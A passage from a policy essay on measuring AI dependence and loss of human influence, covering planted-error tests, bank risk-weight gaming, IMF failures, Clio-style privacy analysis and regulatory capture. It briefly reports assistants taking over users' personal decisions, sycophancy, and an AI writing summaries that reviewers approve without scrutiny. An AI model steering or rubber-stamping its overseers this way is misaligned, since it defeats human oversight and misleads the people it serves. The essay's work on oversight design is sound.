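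The overrule rate can badly mislead. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 claims, and officers in each office overrule the AI on 20 of them. In one office, the AI made 20 mistakes and the officers caught them all. In the other, it made 100 mistakes and the officers caught 20. Both offices have an overrule rate of 2%, but in the second office 80 people got the wrong decision.

A better test would be to plant a few wrong recommendations, see how many the officers catch, and correct the rest before they affect anyone. The officers in the first office would probably catch nearly all of them and those in the second about a fifth. Officers should also decide some claims without seeing the recommendation, which would show whether they could still do the job unaided. Moon and Boudreaux similarly want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping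 people with the necessary expertise.

The British survey has a simpler measure that other sectors could copy right away. The measure is how much freedom firms give AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents. Some 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had ones that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement.

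That is a useful baseline for 2026. But it counts firms rather than decisions, so a bank whose AI agents approved a million loans would count the same as one whose agents booked meeting rooms.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

AI may also affect people's influence over their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million of consumers' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, using a tool that protects users' privacy. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

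The researchers rated each conversation for three dangers. The user might come away with false beliefs, leave a moral judgement to the AI, or let the AI make or carry out a personal decision. They called this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see what the user did next.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. About one conversation in 300 involved a user who seemed severely vulnerable. The risks were greater in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some, the AI wrote complete romantic messages and told users how many hours to wait before sending them, and users came back for the next one. A few users later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, and some said "it wasn't me".

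In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more thumbs-up than average, and they seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Both findings are reasons to doubt that the market will fix this. Sharma and colleagues don't know what caused the apparent increase, which may reflect a change in who leaves ratings.

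The study is good evidence about what happens in conversations, but a council could learn only a little about society from it. It rated each conversation separately, so it can't distinguish 100 people who each asked for one romantic message from one person who asked for 100. It covers one company's consumer product and leaves out the AI that employers, banks and welfare offices use. It also can't show what the same people would have done without AI, and some might have asked a friend who also told them what to do.

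More fundamentally, the study measures disempowerment, which is different from dependence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because satellite navigation is available. They don't consider this disempowering, since the sailor can still go wherever they want. A council that measures dependence by what would be lost if people stopped using AI would mainly need to know what happens to the ship when the satellites fail.

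Gradual disempowerment could also happen without any bad conversations. An assistant might give a laid-off clerk excellent, honest advice about living on less money, but the clerk would still have lost bargaining power.

### Measuring a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that apply to whole societies. These include AI's share of GDP, how many major business decisions companies delegate to AI, how much widely consumed culture AI creates, how complicated laws become, and how effectively democratic processes still influence outcomes.

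AI's share of GDP could fall as dependence on AI grows, even though it sounds like the most precise measure. Suppose a welfare office pays 20 clerks £30,000 each a year, and then replaces them with an AI system that does all of their work and costs £30,000, a twentieth of the previous wage bill. If the price of AI then halves, so does its contribution to this measure, although the AI still does all of the work. It is also unclear how to divide the credit between a nurse and a triage tool when both contribute to a decision.

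Labour's share of national income is easier to use because statistical agencies already publish it. It would reflect the clerks' lost wages. But it can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and it doesn't show whether the people who still have jobs decide anything.

Human influence is also hard to measure in culture and law. Researchers would have to agree on how much help a novelist can get from an AI system before the book counts as AI's work. Tax law was hard to understand long before AI, so complicated laws might not be a sign that legislators have lost track of what their AI systems are drafting.

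The measure closest to the real worry is how well democratic methods still work. Researchers could compare what voters want with what governments do, and see whether the gap grows fastest in the areas where governments rely most on AI. This would be worth trying, but a growing gap might be due to lobbying or a recession, and it would probably take many years to tell.

Most of these measures track how much AI does, not how much people can still change. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard about gradual disempowerment, has the same limitation. It sets out to gather metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society, along with recent news. This is useful, but more AI activity doesn't always mean less human influence. If AI translates a million films, for example, viewers have more to choose from. Dashboards also can't show how long hospitals could manage without their triage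 tools unless hospitals report it.

Government surveys of business have a similar gap. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers how many British businesses use AI, how often they use it and how important they think it is. Asking what they would do if AI stopped working would bring the survey much closer to measuring dependence.

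### What a council could publish

The indicators fall into roughly three groups:

| Could publish now | Needs new data | Needs an agreed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of financial firms' AI that outside suppliers provide | Which AI models essential services ultimately run on | AI's share of GDP |
| How much freedom financial firms give AI agents | How long each service could run safely without AI | Share of culture that AI creates |
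| How often popular AI services have outages | Which mistakes triage tools share | How critical a service is, compared across sectors |
| Labour's share of national income | How many planted errors officials catch, and who draws up their options | When lost influence becomes irreversible |

The council's first job should be to collect the data in the middle column, which would take money and a legal right to question suppliers, but little new theory. Within a year or two, a council with both could probably say which AI models a country's emergency departments rely on, and which hospitals had tried a fallback that worked. It could not yet combine results for hospitals, banks and courts into one national score, because nobody has agreed how many hours without card payments are as bad as an hour without triage.

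A council should publish its measures of human influence separately rather than combine them into an average. The average could stay level if wages rose while welfare officers stopped noticing wrong decisions, and those two changes call for different responses.

The council would most want to know whether the loss of human influence had become irreversible, but this is also what it is least likely to measure in time. Moon and Boudreaux describe where that loss would end, but a society might lose the ability to turn back long before then. A single institution can test whether it still has that ability. For example, a welfare office could make its decisions without the AI for one week a year. But nobody can take AI out of a whole economy for a week to see whether workers regain their bargaining power.

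## Whether the indicators would be gamed or give false reassurance

An indicator may describe firms accurately until a council starts judging them by it. A firm that wants its AI to look well supervised can have staff approve more of the AI's decisions without giving anyone more say over them. Even accurate indicators can do harm if ministers take a good result to mean there is nothing to worry about.

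### Goodhart's law

Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, describes how a reliable statistic failed at the Bank of England. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank, helped to show that incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people would hold. The Bank used this result to argue that it should end its direct limits on bank lending and control the amount of money through interest rates instead.

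The limits ended in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship no longer held. Lending and bank deposits grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied. Goodhart thinks the reform itself explains much of this, because it encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better rates. Some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money back. Similar relationships failed in most developed countries at about this time, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its guide.

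Goodhart's law holds that when a government relies on a statistical pattern to control something, the pattern collapses. Goodhart presented this as a "jocular footnote" at a conference in 1975.

In this story, the banks were competing for customers rather than trying to fool the Bank of England. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can come apart from its purpose, and only one requires somebody with different aims from the regulator's. Suppose a council ranks hospitals by how quickly they can switch to manual triage in a drill:

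| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example in the drills |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best scores also selects for luck | The fastest hospital happened to have few patients that day |
| Extremal | A pattern breaks down at extreme values | Ten minutes is better than 30, but a hospital that takes one minute is skipping checks |
| Causal | The regulator's own action breaks the link | The council hands out a checklist that helps in drills but not in real outages |
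| Adversarial | Somebody exploits the measure | A hospital holds its drill on a quiet Sunday with its best nurses |

The hospital in the last row is gaming the measure. In the other rows, the measure can stop reflecting what it was meant to even if everyone is honest. A council needs to know which problem it has, because a fine might stop hospitals from staging their drills but won't fix an honest drill that is unrealistic.

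### How banks lowered their risk weights

Bank capital rules offer a well-tested precedent, because researchers can compare the risks that banks reported with what later happened to their loans.

A bank must hold an amount of capital, or shareholders' money, that depends on each loan's risk weight. Suppose a bank has lent £100 million and must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted loans. It needs £8 million if the loans have a risk weight of 100%, but £4 million if the risk weight is 50%.

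Older rules put loans into broad categories with fixed weights. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, also let banks calculate weights from their own models if a supervisor approved them. The models estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate lets the bank hold less capital. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which supervisors had to monitor.

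Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 countries and found that average risk weights fell after supervisors approved the banks' models. Better measurement alone could not explain the fall. In a column for VoxEU, they added that such falls were especially common among banks short of capital, which had the most to gain.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig ran a more convincing test in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021). German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so two banks could lend to the same company in the same year under different rules. Both had to estimate the company's chance of default, but only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22–29% lower, which cut the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5–17.5%.

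The models also underestimated how many borrowers defaulted. If the banks had used actual default rates, their required capital for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher. The banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new system than on their other loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky.

This looks like gaming, which Behn and colleagues consider the most natural explanation. But when an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate didn't change significantly. The underestimation was worse for loans that banks made after the reform, so the new incentives may have changed which loans they made and how well their models worked. Even with detailed records of individual loans, it is hard to tell how much of the underestimation was deliberate.

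### The 72.5% floor

The Basel Committee, which sets international bank rules, later limited how far banks could lower their risk-weighted totals by using their own models. Under its final post-crisis reforms, a bank's total can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard calculation gives. If the standard calculation gives £100 million and the bank's model gives £50 million, the bank must use £72.5 million.

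The floor prevents the largest understatements but allows smaller ones. A bank whose honest figure was £100 million could still report £85 million. The floor also penalises a bank whose loans are safe enough to justify £50 million.

*The Informational Content of Bank Risk Weights* (Bruno, Corielli and colleagues, 2026) compares European banks' risk weights with a measure of risk derived from share prices. The two were unrelated on average, but they moved together among banks that used their own models, even among weakly capitalised banks and during the financial crisis. Relying more on standard calculations could therefore lose useful information.

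This is consistent with the German evidence. If every bank reported half its true risk, all the figures would be too low, but they would still rank the banks correctly. A council's indicators could fail in the same way, by correctly showing which hospitals depend most on AI while understating how much all of them depend on it.

### Human approval in 14.4 seconds

Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide claims, and a council tracks the share of AI decisions that a person approves. The insurer has five reviewers, who work eight-hour days and approve 10,000 decisions a day between them. Without any breaks, the time for each decision is:

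$$\frac{5 \times 8 \times 3{,}600}{10{,}000} = 14.4\text{ seconds}$$

The insurer accurately reports 100% human approval. But if reading a claim properly takes five minutes, five reviewers can read only 480 a day, or 4.8% of the total. The insurer would need 105 reviewers to read them all.

The insurer may have hired five people because that was the cheapest way to report 100%. Or it may have started with 480 claims a day, when five reviewers were enough, and never hired more as the business grew. Only the first would be gaming the indicator, but the insurer's report would be identical in both cases.

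AI could make gaming easier. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that detailed rules for individual firms are known and relatively fixed, which makes them a good target for an AI system to optimise against. The most damaging results may be legal, which Danielsson calls "adversarial compliance". If the insurer told an AI system to settle claims as cheaply as possible with 100% approval, the system might learn to write summaries that reviewers accept at a glance. In *AI and Systemic Risk* (2024), Danielsson called it wishful thinking to expect that people will always stay in control of such systems, partly because an AI system may present the options in a way that steers the person choosing.

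Mehta thinks gaming is the most structurally important way his early-warning system could fail, and he borrows three defences from the bank rules. He intended them for labs' risk scores, but they can also be tried on the insurer.

**Standard scoring tables** would make every evaluator score the same facts the same way. If the table counted an approval only when the reviewer had the file open for five minutes, the insurer's score would drop from 100% to zero. But a reviewer could get around this by keeping about 21 files open at once. A better rule would divide the reviewers' paid hours by the hours needed to read every claim, which gives 4.8% however many files are open. The insurer could still cheat by counting staff who mostly do other work, but that would be a false statement that an auditor could check against the payroll.

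**Double disclosure** would make the insurer publish its own figure beside the standard one. Readers would see 100% next to 4.8% and ask why the two differed. It is also the best of the three defences against drift. If claims doubled every year from 480 a day and the insurer hired no more reviewers, its own figure would stay at 100% while the standard figure fell to 50%, 25% and then 12.5%. The council would see the problem in the second year, without having to prove that anyone meant to mislead it.

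**Outside audit** with penalties for misreporting, as Mehta proposes, would not be enough. An auditor who checked the insurer's records would find 10,000 decisions and 10,000 approvals, and so no misreporting to penalise. The auditor would also need permission to plant errors, as in the test for welfare officers. If the reviewers caught only five of 100 planted errors, that would show human approval was not working.

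The three defences are therefore much stronger together. The standard score shows when reviewers have too little time, publication makes the shortage embarrassing, and planted errors show whether reviewers use the time they have.

The German banks' estimates were biased where they determined capital requirements, but did not have the same bias elsewhere. As another defence, a council could therefore collect some information that it promised never to use for penalties or designation, such as anonymous answers from reviewers about how long they spend on a claim. If these answers diverged from the official indicator, the council would know where to investigate. But it would have to leave some of its best evidence out of enforcement decisions.

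### How the IMF reassured the world

An indicator can also mislead even when nobody has tampered with it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and warns governments about dangers, much as a council would for AI. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examines why the Fund gave so few clear warnings before the 2008 crisis.

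The Fund did notice many of the dangers. Its financial stability reports discussed complicated new investments and the risk that markets could run short of cash, but only in general terms, without estimating the possible damage. Its main message remained optimistic. In April 2007, after US house prices had peaked, it forecast continued strong growth and said that global economic risks had declined since the previous September.

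Some people inside the Fund disagreed. In a speech in August 2005, its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The Fund put the speech on its website, but the warning didn't influence its later reports or plans for future work. Members of the Fund's board also objected that its forecasts were too optimistic.

The evaluators blamed groupthink, poor communication between departments, and a belief that rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis more than they blamed missing data. The Fund had needed no new access to data to estimate in April 2008 that financial losses could reach $1 trillion. Several senior staff members feared that strong dissent could "ruin one's career". Many employees also censored themselves because they thought the Fund wouldn't support them against its most powerful member governments.

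The Fund's indicators also had a large gap. In 2001 it began an exercise to identify emerging economies at risk of a crisis. Using data from September 2007, it rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme as moderately or highly vulnerable. But the exercise left out rich countries, including the United States and Britain, where the financial crisis began. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments that they were on the list.

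In 2009, IMF staff showed that a new version of the exercise, using data available in 2006, would have rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high-risk. But they designed that version after the crisis, so this doesn't prove they would have spotted the danger in time. The evaluators also had hindsight, and acknowledged that their ranking of the causes was partly subjective. Still, a council would face similar pressures, and its staff might find it easier to criticise a small software company than a supplier that half the government relies on.

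### What a clean report is worth

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a country has become harmfully dependent on AI. Suppose also that the council's indicators raise an alarm 40% of the time if it has and 10% of the time if it hasn't.

Imagine 100 such countries. Twenty have harmful dependence, and the indicators miss 12 of them. The other 80 don't, and 72 of these correctly get a clean report. So 84 countries get clean reports, and 12 of them are in trouble:

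$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 14\%$$

The clean report has lowered the probability only from 20% to about 14%, which may be too little to change a government's decision.

The result depends heavily on how good the indicators are. With the same 20% starting point and 10% false alarms:

| Chance that the indicators detect harmful dependence | Probability of harm after a clean report | Probability of harm after an alarm |
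|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 70% |
| 80% | 5% | 67% |
| 40% | 14% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 21% | 11% |

At 10%, the indicators are useless because alarms are equally common whether or not anything is wrong. Gaming could produce the result in the bottom row. If the most dependent firms work hardest to look safe, a clean report makes it slightly more likely that something is wrong.

Several clean reports in a row would be more reassuring than one only if each could catch what the others missed. After five independent clean reports, the probability of harm would fall to about 3%. If the council used the same indicators each year and got the same result for the same reasons, the later reports would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 14%. Danielsson describes a similar mistake in finance, where supervisors may treat agreement between firms' reports as evidence even though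 the firms, and perhaps the supervisors, all use the same AI model.

### Is it more dangerous to have no monitor?

Mehta acknowledges that his own plan could give false reassurance, because ratios and tiers borrowed from banking might bring "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make them work in banking. He proposes treating the numbers as provisional and testing them in exercises that could prove them wrong. This is a good answer if the council decides in advance what result would make it drop an indicator. Otherwise it could explain away every bad result, and ministers might start quoting the numbers long before the tests were finished.

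Supporters of a council can also reply that people reassure themselves without one. If a hospital's AI has worked for three years, its managers may assume it will keep working. But a lack of reported problems isn't evidence of safety when nobody is looking for them, so the probability in the example should stay at 20%, whereas a clean report at least justifies lowering it to 14%.

But an official body can persuade cautious people to take more risk. Before 2008 the IMF encouraged Germany and Canada to make their banks more innovative and profitable, and some of the restrictions it wanted to remove helped protect them in the crisis. It also recommended that India keep opening its financial markets, and some senior Indian officials believe moving slowly helped their country. Similarly, a hospital that practises manual triage every month might stop if a council announced that dependence on AI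 was under control.

The reply is therefore a good argument for having a monitor, but it doesn't excuse one that overstates what it knows. Much depends on how the council writes its reports, and the law that creates the council could set some rules for them.

The council should publish its main finding alongside what it did not examine. For example, it might report that it found no dangerous shared supplier in the 60% of emergency departments it examined, rather than that hospitals are safe. If a company refuses to answer, the council should list it as "not assessed". Between 2004 and 2007 the United States repeatedly declined the IMF's full assessment of its financial system, and a prominent notice of this would have given readers important information. The assessment might not have helped much, since an IMF follow-up in Britain in 2006 concluded that the country's banks were among the strongest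 in the rich world.

The council should also state how often its indicators detect the problem and how often they raise false alarms. In *AI and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson urges financial authorities to overcome their reluctance to report the statistical accuracy of their models. For human approval, the council could estimate its detection rate by planting errors in work submitted for approval. For supplier failures, it could hold surprise drills to test its register's predictions of which services would stop. There are no past cases of a permanent loss of human influence to test against, so the council should report its detection rate for that as "unknown". This would make it harder for a minister to present a clean report as proof of safety.

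Finally, staff and board members should be able to publish dissenting opinions. Rajan's experience shows that publication isn't enough, since anyone could read his speech and the Fund still did nothing. The council should have to name somebody to investigate each serious dissent and publish a reply within, say, 90 days. A long list of vague worries would be easy to ignore, as the IMF's were, so dissenters should have to estimate the harm they expect and say what evidence would change their minds.

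## Whether monitoring would become surveillance of AI users

A council could give the state another reason to look through people's conversations with chatbots. People ask chatbots about health concerns and legal worries they might not share with a friend, and look to them for emotional support. One account might hold a year of questions about a lump, a divorce and whom to vote for. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns that these conversations can feel more private than they are. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article that called chatbots "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data" that police and opponents in a lawsuit can seek.

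The risk of surveillance is greatest if the council tries to measure AI's influence on what people believe. Somebody would have to examine what people ask and what the AI tells them, then decide which beliefs are false. The scale that Sharma and colleagues used to rate conversations with Claude includes "you're right about the government plot" as an example of an AI confirming a delusion. With the council, a government agency would be rating such conversations. Most such plots are imaginary, but some governments do plot against their critics.

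Even an honest council could do harm. A woman who thought officials might see her questions might not ask an AI how to leave a violent husband. A council that began by producing statistics could also later come under the control of a government that wants to know who is asking about protests.

### When a hostile government inherits the system

Mehta, who proposes an early-warning system for AI labs, worries that a government coordinator could use safety reports to spy on what labs' systems can do, force labs to help intelligence agencies, or punish labs that had fallen out of favour. Labs might begin reporting voluntarily to a government they trusted, and a hostile government could later make reporting compulsory without changing the system's design.

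Mehta's reports would leave out user data, so the labs are the likeliest victims. His safeguards could also protect the public from a council, but a determined government could get around most of them:

| Safeguard | How it could work for a council | What a hostile government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | Penalties for using the data to investigate a person | Change the law |
| Data minimisation | The council never collects conversations | Start collecting them |
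| Independent oversight | A board publishes reports on who used the data | Replace the board |
| Judicial review | Companies can challenge a demand for data in court | Ignore or replace the judges |
| Sunset clause | The council's powers expire unless the legislature renews them | Renew them, if it controls the legislature |

Mehta proposes judicial review only for designating labs and escalating incidents, so a council would have to extend it to data requests. He accepts that the safeguards only reduce the risk. Data minimisation is the strongest safeguard, because a new government can't search records that nobody collected.

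A new government could inherit the council's means of collecting data. If every AI company had installed software that sent the council daily figures, that government might be able to monitor users just by changing what the software sent. It would be safer for company staff to prepare occasional reports by hand, because they could refuse an improper request.

### Four ways to get the data

A council could learn about AI use from surveys, from totals that AI companies report, from analysis inside a company, or from raw logs of conversations.

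| Source | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Risk to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household and business surveys | What people think they would do without AI | Influence that people don't notice or won't admit | Low, since people can decline to answer |
| Totals from providers | How many people use AI, and how often | Whether they could manage without it | Low if the groups are large |
| Privacy-preserving analysis inside a provider | Common patterns in conversations | Rare cases and changes in one person over time | Moderate, depending on the method and the company |
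| Raw logs | People's exact words over months or years | What they do after the chat, or could do without AI | Very high |

Reading users' conversations with AI would be the most intrusive way to measure dependence, and it would be less informative than a drill or even a survey. A council could read every question a nurse asked a triage tool and still not know whether the nurse could do triage without it. A drill would show that by having the nurse work without the tool.

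Competitors could learn about a company's customers from its totals, so companies have commercial reasons to keep the totals secret. The council's legal right to question suppliers would therefore have to cover a few standard figures.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic's Clio is a well-documented example of analysis inside a provider. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns conversations into general patterns:

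1. An AI model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then groups similar answers together.
3. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
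5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse.

Clio might put a conversation about a user's resignation letter in a group called "help with workplace letters". In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, it put 94% into the right broad category. An audit of results from 5,000 real conversations found no groups with private information.

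Sharma and colleagues added a way to rate individual conversations. A small model first screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest for each type of danger and summarised the worrying behaviour, and the software grouped these summaries as in Clio. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This standard is lenient, because it treats "moderate" as close to "severe", and two people choosing levels at random would meet it 62.5% of the time. The screening also removed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations.

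Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules. For this, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Before the 2024 US elections, it used Claude to pick out conversations about politics and voting, then grouped them with Clio. After further review, it removed some accounts, mostly for campaigning that its rules prohibit.

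A company may have good reasons to do this, but a government could use the same method to find its opponents. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. At that rate, a government could sort a billion conversations for less than half a million dollars.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

Anthropic says in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that employees who use Clio for this kind of research can't see raw conversations through it. Outsiders can't easily check this claim or the accuracy of Clio's summaries.

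In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies using the tool, by then renamed Anthropic Insights: a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026). The Stanford group found that people handed Claude consequential tasks in over half of conversations, but set the direction themselves in nearly three-quarters. A council would want this kind of information about human influence.

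The researchers never saw the conversations. Instead, Claude answered their questions about each one. A badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and nobody could check them against the originals. The researchers had first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked there failed on conversations from Claude's users.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes other weaknesses. Claude tends to exaggerate problems, so it might label a group of conversations "uncritical sycophancy" when it had merely agreed with users. Anthropic reviewed the results before sharing them, and altered or removed less than 5% of the groups in each study. The studies also left out business customers, as Sharma and colleagues had.

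A council could check such results with a panel of volunteers who agreed to let researchers read their chats. If the company's method put the volunteers' conversations in the wrong categories, the council would know to distrust the company's figures for other users. This check would require volunteers who resemble ordinary users, but people with more to hide would be less likely to join.

Experts also disagree about how well Clio protects privacy. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results of the three studies, and the team failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that the audit didn't adequately consider attackers who add their own conversations. They attacked a local copy of Clio using invented medical chats. In samples of about 1,000 chats, an attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom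 could confidently learn the disease in up to 65% of cases, depending on which AI models the copy used. The figure was 2% with Claude models, 100,000 chats and five known symptoms.

Anthropic considers such attacks impractical, partly because it doesn't reveal which dates a study covers until afterwards. That may be a fair defence of an occasional research project, but a council that published figures every quarter would lose some of this protection. Even a 2% success rate is worrying if people can't opt out.

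### What differential privacy protects

Totals can also reveal information about individuals. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as showing medium frustration. It omits the high-frustration category because it is too small, but readers can work out that one conversation belongs there.

Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to published figures. It guarantees that including one person's data changes the probability of any result by only a limited amount:

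$$P(\text{result with the data}) \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{result without the data})$$

The same limit applies in the other direction. The privacy parameter *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are stronger. At *ε* = 1, a result can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with the person's data as without it. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has this standard deviation:

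$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2} \times \Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Here Δ is the most that one person can add to the count. Suppose 2,000 users asked an AI about ending a marriage. If each user counts once, the standard deviation of the noise at *ε* = 1 is about 1.4, so the council might publish 1,999 or 2,002. Nobody could tell from that figure whether a particular person had asked, and it would be just as useful as the exact count.

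If the council counted conversations instead, and each user could add up to 100, the standard deviation would be about 141. That would hardly matter for a total of 50,000 conversations, but it could hide a pattern that appeared in only 150. Counting people is therefore better for privacy and also prevents one heavy user from looking like 100 dependent ones.

Each additional release weakens the privacy protection. If the council released the count of users every month and wanted *ε* to total 1 over the year, each release would have an *ε* of 1/12, and the standard deviation of the noise would rise from 1.4 to about 17.

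Tamkin and colleagues thought Clio's detailed written summaries made formal guarantees like this difficult. *Urania* (2025) gets around the problem by using an AI model to extract keywords from conversations, then using differentially private methods to group the conversations and decide what to release. The guarantee holds even if the model fails to remove private details. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) uses the method to study requests for AI images without viewing individual conversations.

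Differential privacy protects the published figure, but the company still stores the conversations, and a hacker or a court order could expose them. A council should therefore never require companies to keep chats longer than they otherwise would. The noise that differential privacy adds also doesn't hide facts about a whole group. If a report showed that many people in a small religious community were asking how to leave it, its leaders could punish members without knowing who had asked.

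### The database of American share trades

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has had a long fight over a similar system. In 2012 it told stock exchanges to plan the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders and trades. Its reasons resemble those for a dependence council, because regulators had scattered records and couldn't easily follow an order from one market to another.

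The plan the SEC approved in 2016 also called for collecting personal information about investors. Critics saw this as spying on millions of people who had done nothing wrong. Plaintiffs in a Texas lawsuit accused the SEC of enabling "dystopian surveillance", according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*. Law360 reported that in October 2024 a judge refused to halt the data collection during the case because halting it would cause chaos and disruption.

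The SEC gradually removed the personal information anyway. In 2020 it dropped the requirement to report social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it exempted most Americans' names, addresses and birth years. SIFMA (2025), a financial industry group that had objected for a decade, welcomed the decision. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) extended the exemption to all customers in January 2026 and required the database's operator to delete the details it already held.

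The database still gives each investor an anonymous code, which lets regulators follow that person's trades across markets. If they need a name, they can ask the broker. The SEC therefore decided that keeping everyone's names in one place was no longer worth the risk of a security breach.

This didn't end the dispute. In April the SEC opened a wider review, covering civil liberties as well as costs, with its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC had expected the system to cost about $56 million a year, but the budget first approved for 2025 was over $248 million. In July the New Civil Liberties Alliance was still pressing the court to hear the case and complaining that Congress had never authorised the database (*Stop the Delays to Lawsuit Against SEC’s Illegal CAT Mass Data Dragnet*, 2026).

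The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects American borrowers, faced similar criticism in 2014. Congress's auditors found that it had access to data on up to 596 million credit-card accounts, and Senator Mike Crapo called this an "unwarranted, unwelcome intrusion", F&I and Showroom reported. However, the Bureau itself had collected data on only 25 to 75 million accounts, and rarely with names or addresses, according to Government Executive's *Federal Consumer Watchdog Has Data on Up to 600 Million Credit-Card Accounts* (2014).

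Nearly half of the auditors' recommendations concerned missing written procedures, including procedures for anonymizing data, according to the National Law Review. The Bureau accepted the recommendations. Representative Carolyn Maloney said the report put the accusations to rest, but the next Congress held a hearing on the Bureau's "mass data collection program".

A council should learn from both cases and exclude personal data from the start, with its limits written into law. The SEC needs such data to identify people who break the law, but a council studying dependence wouldn't need names or even a code for each user.

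### Which half needs personal data?

The council would need almost no personal data to monitor correlated reliance, because its register would list hospitals' AI models and fallbacks, not their patients. The register would still need strong security, because a list of hospitals without a fallback would be valuable to an attacker.

Much of the work on human influence can also be done without reading private conversations. Examples include tracking labour's share of national income and planting errors in a welfare office's files to test whether staff can still overrule AI. The council should receive the test results for the whole office rather than for each officer, since the test could otherwise become a way to watch staff.

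Chats are most useful for studying how AI influences beliefs and personal decisions, but even here the council could start by testing the AI. Researchers could invent 1,000 users who ask about elections, illnesses and family quarrels, and record what popular chatbots tell them. They could repeat the test after each update to see whether the advice had become more one-sided. This wouldn't show how real people respond, so the council would also need surveys and volunteers. If those left an important question unanswered, it could ask companies for differentially private counts.

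The risk of surveillance is a decisive reason not to give a council raw logs, but a much weaker objection to a register of institutions. The law should forbid the council from receiving conversations or account identifiers without the user's consent. The drawback is that the council could follow one person's growing reliance on AI over several years only if that person volunteered.

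## Whether industry or politicians would capture the council

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Suppose one company supplies the triage tool in all 100 hospitals, and a council is deciding whether to put the tool under extra supervision. The company could help pay for the council, lend it experts, or offer the council's staff better jobs. The health minister who bought the tool could appoint council members who won't object to it. The company might even ask for stricter rules, if it could afford to follow them and its smaller rivals couldn't.

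A defence against one of these dangers may not protect against the others. For example, even if the council refused the company's money, the minister would still choose its members. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which the Treasury Secretary chairs, has faced pressure from both companies and politicians, so its record is a useful test.

### Four designations and a lawsuit

FSOC's main power is to designate a large nonbank financial company if it decides that trouble there could threaten the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve must then supervise that company under stricter rules. When all ten voting seats are filled, designation requires seven votes, including the Treasury Secretary's.

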